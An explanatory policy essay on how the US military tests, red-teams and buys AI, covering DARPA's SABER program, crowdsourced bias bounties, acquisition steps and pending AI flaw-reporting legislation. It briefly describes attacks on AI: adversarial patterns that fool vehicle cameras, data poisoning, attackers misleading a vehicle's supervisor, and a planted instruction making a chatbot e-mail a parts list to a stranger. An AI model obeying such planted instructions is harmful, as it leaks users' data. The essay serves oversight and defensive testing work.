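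Retraining creates its own testing problem. Suppose engineers retrain the invented program on foggy images. Its error rate falls from 60 to 30 percent in degraded conditions but rises from 5 to 15 percent in clear conditions.

| Version | Error on the original test mix | Error in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 10.5% | 38% |
| After retraining | 16.5% | 24% |

The update greatly improves the program for its users, but it would fail a rule that no new version may score worse on the original test. Without such a rule, though, engineers could ruin the program for one region while improving it for another and not notice. The National Academies recommend evaluating a retrained model under both the old and the new conditions, which works if nobody averages the two sets of results.

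Engineers need data from the field to retrain a model on its mistakes. Some makers of self-driving cars record the moments when the driver and the AI disagree. A military system could similarly save each image where an officer rejects its label, but it would miss the errors that a hurried officer accepts. A unit at the front may also have almost no connection for sending data back, whereas cars usually have a good connection to their manufacturer. According to the National Academies, the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI in 2023, though some of this may have improved since.

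### What a crowd can add

The formula's accuracy depends on how complete its list of conditions is, and a crowd can add to that list. Schwartz and colleagues write that members of the public can reveal "off-label" uses that expert testers may not think of. An expert testing a logistics chatbot might ask it, in a full sentence, which helicopters are waiting for a rotor blade. A clerk might type "acft NMC MR blade", meaning aircraft that are not mission capable for lack of a main rotor blade. Another clerk might paste in half a spreadsheet without a question. The error rate may be very different in each of these conditions, and an outside engineer might never think of either.

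A ministry could also ask the public for photographs of ordinary trucks under snow, behind smoke or with the roof torn off, and check whether an unclassified image model still recognizes them as trucks. The results could help testers choose conditions to include in the secret test, though they wouldn't show how the model handles missile launchers.

Crowdsourced contributions can't show how often each condition occurs in field use. If a third of the photographs show snow, that may only mean that many contributors live in Norway. A contest that rewards failures distorts the proportions further. For a chatbot, the portal's logs are a much better source for these proportions, if the ministry allows someone to sort a random sample of real questions.

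Users also change their habits as they adapt to a system, so Schwartz and colleagues want field tests to follow the same people over days or weeks. A nurse may check every summary against the patient's full note on Monday and, after 40 correct summaries, only glance at them by Friday. A one-afternoon exercise would measure only her early, more careful checking.

### SABER and the test range

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is trying to take AI red-teaming into the field. Through its two-year SABER program, it is building a red team to attack self-driving ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have already studied natural distribution shifts extensively, but nobody has practically demonstrated the known attacks on AI in operational settings, so the security risks of battlefield AI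 remain "largely unknown".

Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the SABER program, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers have focused too much on the model. SABER's team may also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data and the communications between them. After four months of planning, the team is scheduled to spend nine months on four exercises with ground vehicles and then repeat the exercises with drones.

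DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes exercises that could not be run through a chat window. Each lasts at least seven days, and the attackers have to deal with several sensors at once. A pattern that fools a color camera is of little use if the vehicle also measures distances with a laser. The organizers vary how much the attackers know, from full access to the model to almost none, which could show how much the usual laboratory advantage matters. They also measure how much computing power the attackers need and whether the attackers can mislead the person supervising the vehicle.

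Seven days is still a small sample. If it rains on only one of them, all the wet-weather results come from one storm at one site, however many times the vehicle drives through it. DARPA planned to hold the exercises on the US East and West Coasts, which won't show much about how the systems would perform in snow in Ukraine. The program also excludes language models and any attack technique classified above secret, so the best methods known to US intelligence may never be used in the tests.

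Measuring ordinary use requires a different sort of trial from SABER, which isn't meant for that purpose. According to DARPA, soldiers of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment used autonomous vehicles from RACER, another of the agency's programs, while playing the enemy in a live exercise in November 2025. They gave the vehicles tasks during the mock battle, while opponents were trying to beat them. Developers at a test site may never think of some of the things soldiers try in that situation.

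One would-be participant asked DARPA whether SABER could use crowdsourced red-teamers if only a cleared group carried out the attacks. DARPA replied that the work would happen on-site, "making distributed operations tough". Everyone at the exercises needs at least a secret clearance, and publications require review. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports that the team consists of government staff and hired specialists, including BAE Systems, which received a $3.9 million contract.

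DARPA's answer rules out having a crowd on the test range, but a crowd could still help prepare the attacks. The agency expects much of the research between exercises to be unclassified. It could hold an open contest to design patterns that confuse an ordinary self-driving car's cameras, print the best 50 and have the cleared team try them on a military vehicle in the rain. The contest would also show other countries which designs to try, so DARPA might reasonably keep the winning entries private until it knew which worked.

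## How findings enter acquisition decisions

Suppose a volunteer reports that the military's chatbot drops safety warnings from long maintenance orders, the organizers accept the report, and cleared staff reproduce the problem on the fielded version. Mechanics are no safer until someone who controls money or permissions acts on the finding. In the US Department of Defense, those people work in several offices and rely on different kinds of evidence.

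The table shows the usual arrangement. Small purchases merge some of the steps, and job titles vary between the services.

| Step | Who usually decides | Evidence they can use | An outsider's way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The command or office that wants the system | Almost anything, including published research | She can write to them, but nobody has to read it |
| Solicitation | The program manager and the contracting officer | Market research and advice from test staff | A reply to a public request for information |
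| Choice of vendor | A source selection official | Whatever the solicitation said would count | None, unless the solicitation creates one |
| Contract terms | The contracting officer, in talks with the vendor | Legal and security advice | None |
| Authority to operate | An authorizing official | Security assessments and scans | The disclosure program, if the public can reach the system |
| Operational test | The service's own test agency, with Pentagon oversight of major programs | Trials with typical users | None, though testers may borrow her scenario |
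| Fielding | The program manager and the commander | Test reports and early complaints | None |
| Renewal | The program manager and the contracting officer | Performance so far, price and the alternatives | None, though officials can read what she has published |

The solicitation, the document that invites companies to make offers, largely determines whether her report can matter. In a formal competition, evaluators judge offers on the factors listed in the solicitation. If those are price, data protection and response time, evaluators can't easily mark a company down for a model that drops warnings. One added sentence, requiring the chatbot to keep every safety warning when it shortens an order, would make her report relevant and give them something to test. So a finding is most valuable before anyone writes the solicitation, which can be many months before the purchase. The department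 often publishes a request for information first, so outsiders can sometimes submit findings that early, though most replies come from companies that hope to sell something.

An authority to operate is an official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running a system on a government network. The authorizing official looks for unpatched software, weak access controls and ways for data to escape, which clearly include a planted instruction that makes the chatbot e-mail a parts list to a stranger. Missing safety warnings are not a security risk in the usual sense, so the official could properly sign without asking about them.

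Renewal gets little attention but may be the easiest time to act on a finding. Many government contracts run for a year, with options to extend. Before using an option, the contracting officer normally has to conclude that extending the contract is the best way to meet the need, considering price and other factors. By then users have had a year to report problems, and competing models are available. On GenAI.mil, which offers models from three vendors, an office could also respond to a finding without ending any contract, by telling mechanics to use a different model for maintenance orders.

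### How a commercial purchase shortens the route

The full acquisition sequence dates from a time when the department paid companies to build things for it. The department doesn't need a development contract for a chatbot that already exists, and it has faster ways to buy one.

An "other transaction" agreement is exempt from most ordinary procurement rules and is often used for prototypes. If companies competed for the prototype and it succeeds, the Defense Department can order full production from the same company without a second competition. OpenAI's 2025 agreement was of this type. It was one of four deals with frontier AI companies that year, each worth up to $200 million, according to Vincent.

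The only competition may take place before there is a prototype to test, so a flaw that a crowd finds in the prototype comes too late to affect the competition's outcome. Officials still have to decide whether the prototype succeeded, and the agreement can define success. If the agreement says that a chatbot may omit warnings from at most 1 percent of orders, a finding that it exceeds that limit could put a production contract at risk, but the same finding makes no difference if success means only that the chatbot ran on the network for six months.

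Tradewinds, the CDAO's online marketplace, is even faster. Companies pitch their products in five-minute videos, assessors mark promising products as ready for purchase, and offices across the department can then buy them without running their own competition. The videos are very poor evidence of how often a product fails, though they are a reasonable way to learn what it is for.

Officials can also reuse an earlier authorization. The CDAO's summary of Task Force Lima's work says that procurement designed around hardware "significantly" hinders generative AI, and that network authorization can't keep up with it. It recommends authorizations that are acceptable across the department and a dashboard that lists which language model platforms have one. Reuse spreads the first official's mistakes, since later offices may not check again. But if the shared file noted that the chatbot drops warnings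 from long orders, every office that reused the authorization would see it. This file may be the most useful place for the department to record an outsider's finding.

A vendor can replace the model behind a subscription with a newer version without changing the contract or the price, which leaves an office with no new solicitation or vendor choice to make. Chang and colleagues found that only the newer versions of ChatGPT failed some of their medical prompts, so a buyer might want a say in such updates. A contract can require notice and a retest before a new version goes live, if someone asks for that clause.

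### What the CDAO promised to produce

The CDAO said its military medicine pilot would yield benchmark datasets that "can be used to evaluate future vendors and tools", according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’*. A spokesperson added that the office was producing a playbook so that other parts of the department could run their own crowdsourced tests. Officials also expected the results to shape policy.

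It is unclear whether the CDAO ever finished the datasets or the playbook, or whether any purchase drew on them. DefenseScoop reported only that the office had promised them. The CDAO now offers an AI Assurance Toolkit, available on both public and controlled networks, and lists acquisition teams among its intended users. The toolkit would suit both products, but the office doesn't mention them or the crowdsourced tests in its description. The toolkit is also for self-evaluation, so the people who fill it in may be the ones who want the project to go ahead. The CDAO may have shared its datasets only inside the department, and a contracting officer may have used them without saying so, but there is no evidence of such use in either account.

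The datasets would be the most valuable of these products, because a solicitation can name a dataset and say how much the score counts. They would also be easy to build badly. Take two equally good models, each of which fails on 100 of 1,000 questions, with no connection between one model's failures and the other's. Testers try only the first model and save the 100 questions that it got wrong. The dataset then gives these results, if each model answers the same way every time:

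| Model | Failures on all 1,000 questions | Failures on the 100 saved questions |
|---|---|---|
| The one that testers attacked | 100 | 100 |
| The newcomer | 100 | About 10 |

The CDAO's pilot compared three models. A dataset built only from its 800 reports would consist of questions that those models handled badly, so a buyer who used it to compare them with a newer model would overrate the newer one. Adding a random sample of questions that the three models answered well would reduce this bias, but that is possible only if the organizers kept the conversations that produced no report.

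The office would also have to decide how much of the test to publish. Companies can train their models on public questions, and those models may then score well without having improved. But if none of the test is public, a losing company can't check whether it was fair. Publishing half of the questions and keeping the other half for scoring would mostly solve both problems.

An effect on policy is much harder to trace, because policies rarely list the evidence behind them. The spokesperson made one checkable commitment, that the fielded systems would follow the risk management practices in the White House's national security memorandum on AI if the two medical uses fell under it. But the Biden administration, which issued the memorandum, left office less than three weeks after the spokesperson made that commitment.

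### The rules since January 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 makes speed the priority for buyers. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote its slogan "speed wins" and its view that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Hegseth also asked for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and made a vendor's ability to support this a main criterion for future purchases. In June a presidential memorandum gave the department 120 days, until about 3 October, to revise its procurement processes so that it could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors.

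Congress has moved somewhat in the other direction through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets policy for the department. Many of the nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act speed up adoption, but Section 1533 orders a team led by the CDAO to write a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models and guidelines for buying new ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the department's ethical principles among the contents.

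The framework is due in June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. By then GenAI.mil will have been open for just over two years. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the schedule is too slow for a technology with several new frontier models a year. They also point out that Congress set no minimum level of performance, but accept that a number written into law would soon become outdated.

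Their best criticism concerns the definition of a major system, which covers only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department and excludes those still in research or testing. GenAI.mil and Maven qualify, with many times that number of users. A tool that helps 40 analysts choose targets would not qualify, though a mistake in it could matter far more than a mistake in a travel form. It is unclear how the department must assess these smaller systems.

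The act doesn't settle whether the new testing procedures will include outsiders. Section 1513 does give outsiders a formal way to contribute, because it tells the department to work with industry and academia on security requirements for AI contractors. The section's list of threats includes data poisoning, adversarial tampering and insiders. Officials must then put the requirements into the procurement regulations or do something similar, after weighing the benefits against how much the requirements would slow AI down. Academic red-teamers who can't get their reports read during a purchase might have more influence by helping to write the requirements for later purchases.

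Other provisions affect the later steps. Section 1521 sets mandatory timelines for authorizing officials who review cloud services, which leaves less time for findings to reach them. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* lists an "alternative test and evaluation pathway" for new warfighting capabilities. The Congressional Research Service describes Section 1507, which bars the department from eliminating certain red teams that support operational tests without first giving Congress a certification. Although these are professional cyber teams rather than crowds, they are among the few testers with both access to real systems and an official role in the process.

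### Fewer people to oversee operational tests

Congress had reason to protect those teams. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. The office oversees trials in which typical users try major systems under realistic conditions, and it reports to both Congress and the secretary.

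Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The office would keep the duties required by law. Defenders of the cuts can also point out that the Army, the Navy and the Air Force have their own test agencies, which run most of the trials, so part of the central office's work was reviewing their testing.

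That second check matters because a service's test agency belongs to the service that wants the system. A colonel who reports that a popular program doesn't work is giving bad news to the generals who asked for it. The central office was more independent of those generals, and critics of the cuts feared that with half the staff it would have to oversee fewer programs or oversee them less closely. The cuts were especially badly timed for AI, because Task Force Lima had recently named the office as a partner for adopting new ways to test generative AI.

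The cuts probably affect office chatbots less than target recognition, because a subscription to a commercial chatbot may never get a formal operational test. For such a purchase, the review for an authority to operate may be the last time anyone outside the program examines the system before people use it.

### Security tests before ChatGPT, and the Army's green check mark

ChatGPT Mil took from February to the end of August 2026 to reach GenAI.mil, which shows how slow even a shortened route can be. Defense One reported that it joined "after months of security testing", but officials haven't published the tests or the results. The announced Impact Level 5 clearance covers only data protection, so it doesn't show whether anyone measured how often the system gives wrong answers, or whether the testers knew about flaws that outsiders had found in the public version.

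At that pace, the department would miss the strategy's 30-day target by nearly six months. Part of the delay must have come from building a separate product, so the next version should go faster. Officials can save time without risk by removing the waiting between tests. Shortening the tests themselves would also save time, but it carries risk.

The Army's Project Gatekeeper, which went live on 23 October 2026, lets a company upload its code to an Army platform and run automated security checks before there is a contract or even a solicitation. Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*, reports that the project aims to automate an authorization process that often takes months. Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, wants a company to be able to log in, submit its code and "get the green check mark" within minutes.

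Users currently need a Department of Defense access card, but the Army plans to open the platform to the public through Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service. Members of the public will then be able to submit their own software, but Mitchell gives no indication that they could examine anyone else's, so the plan doesn't amount to crowdsourced testing.

David Wright, the chief architect of the Army's software center, said the idea "is not to lessen the security requirements" but to give companies immediate feedback. That reasoning seems fair for ordinary code. A small company that learns it has used an outdated component can replace it the next day, and the Army gets safer software without paying anyone to write a report.

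A chatbot can pass these checks and still behave badly. Scanning its code may reveal an unsafe login page, but a tendency to drop safety warnings comes from the model's weights and instructions, and it appears only when someone gives the model a long maintenance order and reads the answer. The Army plans to add frontier AI models to Gatekeeper to strengthen the security tools and help decide which flaws to fix first. The same models could in principle run behavioral tests, including prompts that earlier crowds had found, but Mitchell doesn't mention a plan to do this. Until there is one, a busy buyer could easily assume that the green check mark covers the chatbot's behavior too.

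### Terms of use and the Anthropic dispute

A contract could give outside findings some force by letting independent testers examine the military version, requiring the vendor to fix serious flaws by a deadline, and allowing the department to withhold money until a retest. The main contract dispute of 2026 was not about these terms.

Anthropic wanted terms barring the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The department insisted on using any AI it bought for all "lawful purposes". According to Vincent, the department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in late August a federal district judge called the government's actions "illegal and baseless". The two sides were still in dispute in October.

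By September the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Claude, which shows how fast it can drop a major model when its leaders want to. Officials therefore can't say that replacing a model is impractical once people depend on it. However, they made this switch over permitted uses rather than a tester's finding, and its cost isn't public.

The department's preferred contract wording also affects who can respond to a finding. Suppose a red team shows that a model misreads casualty reports that contain abbreviations. A vendor with its own usage rules could forbid using the model to summarize casualty reports until it had fixed the problem. Under a contract that allows all lawful uses, the vendor can warn the department and work on a fix, but only the department can stop the use, because it is lawful. There is a good argument for leaving that decision to the department,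 since a vendor shouldn't be able to switch off a tool in the middle of an operation. But this makes it more important that the department's officials hear about the flaw and have the power to act.

### A reporting program in the fiscal 2027 bill

Congress is considering a more direct way for findings to reach acquisition decisions. A May 2026 draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create one department-wide program for reporting, tracking and repairing AI flaws. One of the program's stated purposes is to "inform testing, procurement, cybersecurity, and deployment decisions".

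A designated official would sort each report by whether it needed a response from the whole department, one program or a local office. For the most serious group, the department would need a written plan and proof that the repair was in place "before continued operational use". This requirement would be much stronger than anything in the CDAO's exercises, whose organizers could forward a finding but couldn't make anyone stop using the model.

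The draft also defines a vulnerability broadly, to include any "systemic issue" that could materially affect the mission, create a safety risk or lead to unintended behavior. Dropped safety warnings would clearly fit, and it would be easier to argue that a chatbot's preference for men does too than it is under the department's existing rules.

The draft's protected reporting route is open only to service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors. The clinicians in the military medicine pilot could use it, but most of the people who entered the bias bounty couldn't. A volunteer could ask a friend in the military to submit her report, but an official might object that she had found the flaw in a public chatbot, while the program covers AI systems "within the Department of Defense". The draft could easily be amended to add a public form, since it already tells the department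 to learn from vulnerability disclosure programs, and the department has run one that is open to the public since 2016.

The law firm Wiley raises concerns for contractors in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). It notes that the draft protects a person from punishment only "on the basis of that report alone", so the department could still act on other grounds. It also suggests that companies may hesitate to show the government unfinished models if every weakness could become a report. That would be a drawback, because models are cheapest to fix before they are finished.

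Another part of the same draft could leave little time for findings to affect a decision. It would set up a framework to get AI systems onto the department's main platforms within 30 days of their public release, which would give the strategy's target a legal basis. The framework includes adversarial testing and a register of each system's versions and security status. The CDAO's bias bounty was open for about a month, and judging finished after that, so a similar exercise would miss the 30-day deadline even if it began on release day. A standing group of testers might meet it. Under the department's 2023 bounty contract, invited researchers could start work in under 72 hours, which would leave about 27 days for testing, judging and a decision.

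None of this is law. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, and the text may have changed since the May draft. A Senate vote to begin debate on a separate version had failed 50–46 a week earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that trade groups were still asking Congress in early November to use the defense bill to renew a law on sharing cyber threat information. Basumallik and colleagues write that both chambers' versions contain provisions on AI incident and vulnerability reporting, which improves the chances that such provisions will survive.

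### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed making companies responsible for reporting. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Vincent described on 8 October 2026, would give the defense secretary 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more.

| What the contractor must do | Deadline |
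|---|---|
| Certify that the information it has given the department is still accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |
| Report national security incidents, such as theft of a model's weights | 72 hours after discovery |
| Report material vulnerabilities or worrying behavior in the model | Seven days after discovering that the issue is material |

Companies would also have to explain their security measures, say who can access a model's weights, and disclose past cases in which safeguards were evaded or a model acted without being prompted.

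The threshold's effect depends heavily on how officials count a developer's sales. Each of the four 2025 deals was worth "up to" $200 million, but the department may end up paying far less. A developer whose model reaches the military inside another company's product might have no large contract of its own. If the final rules ignore such sales, they could miss a model that thousands of people use.

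The duty to report would probably cover flaws found by outsiders. As Vincent describes the bill, the duty depends on what the contractor has discovered, and she mentions no exception for flaws that somebody else pointed out. The timing is a bigger problem. Suppose a volunteer reports the missing warnings to the vendor on 1 March, and the vendor's staff take until 10 May to reproduce the problem and conclude that it is material. The seven days start then, so a report to the department on 17 May would be on time, 77 days after the volunteer's. If the staff decide that the missing warnings aren't material, the department may never hear about them.

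A vendor has nothing to report until it reaches a conclusion, so it has a slight incentive not to look too closely at what outsiders send it. A second deadline would fix this, such as requiring the vendor to reach a conclusion within 30 days of receiving a credible report. The department could also ask for a list of the reports the vendor has rejected.

Too much reporting would also be a problem. Testers in the spring 2025 Gray Swan contest recorded over 62,000 successful attacks on 22 models. If each counted as an evasion of safeguards, the department would receive so many reports that the few important ones would be hard to find. A requirement to report only material flaws is therefore sensible, but the senators or the department will have to define "material" carefully.

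The bill may matter more for espionage than for testing. Banks told Vincent that it would help the Pentagon "stop insider threats", while Gillibrand complained of powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* reports that he worked on similar reporting language for the defense authorization act. In the House, Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed a much milder version, with guidance on insider threats that contractors wouldn't have to follow. If negotiators drop parts of the Senate bill to reach an agreement, they are more likely to cut the seven-day rule on model flaws than the provisions on spies.

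### Testing thresholds against speed

*Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that the department lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI and should make tests a condition of purchase. It recommends that vendors take part in benchmarking before the department awards a contract. It also calls for safety thresholds, a central store of benchmarks and continued testing after deployment. Workshops would teach procurement officers to use the scores. This training matters because a contracting officer who doesn't understand a score will probably go by price.

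The memo gives crowdsourced testing little role. It recommends internal red-teaming because the department knows its missions and the classified threats better than any vendor. That is true, but the memo proposes to give the job to the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which the CDAO set up in December 2024 to speed up the adoption of AI. A unit with that mission is a strange choice to decide whether to delay a model. Outsiders have no deadline for getting the model into service, and they could supply test questions even if insiders did the scoring.

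A threshold also needs more arithmetic than the memo gives it. Imagine a solicitation that allows the chatbot to omit warnings from at most 1 percent of maintenance orders. The simplest test is to give it 300 orders and reject it if it fails once. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1 percent would pass with a probability of

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent

so the test is good at keeping out bad models. But a model that fails half as often, on 0.5 percent of orders, would pass with a probability of only

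0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 22 percent

and the department would reject a model twice as good as it had asked for nearly four times out of five. A longer test that tolerates a few failures is much fairer:

| Test | Model that fails on 1% of orders passes | Model that fails on 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 orders, no failures allowed | 5% | 22% |
| 2,000 orders, up to 12 failures allowed | About 4% | About 79% |

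Machines can write and check most of the 2,000 orders, so the larger test need not take long. A vendor that fails the smaller test has a legitimate complaint, and such complaints could discredit thresholds altogether.

Officials who put speed first have a better argument than their slogans suggest. A defense official told Vincent that the department is moving "at wartime speed" to deploy capabilities "faster than our adversaries can adapt". That is hard to evaluate, but the cost of delay can be estimated for ordinary office work. If half a million people each ask GenAI.mil ten questions a day, and a new model would cut the share of wrong answers from 4 to 3 percent, then waiting 30 days for test results means

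500,000 × 10 × 30 × 0.01 = 1.5 million

additional wrong answers. The percentages are invented, but frontier models do improve quickly, and an old model has undiscovered flaws too. Delay may also push staff toward commercial chatbots that the department doesn't control. Task Force Lima wanted secure government alternatives partly to prevent that.

The argument fails because the calculation treats every wrong answer as equally harmful. A million clumsy travel memos may do less harm than one maintenance order that omits the warning to disconnect the power first. Speed also helps most with routine work that many people do, while the worst flaws may affect only a few users. Under Section 1533, the department must set the level of assessment by the risk of the final use, which is the right approach. A new model could be available for travel forms within days, but for maintenance orders only after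 it had passed the 2,000-order test.

The department would then need to enforce the restriction, because a mechanic who has the new chatbot open for travel forms can also paste a maintenance order into it. The portal could detect maintenance orders and send them to the older, tested model. Otherwise the restriction depends on mechanics knowing about it, and someone has to explain the reason for it to them.
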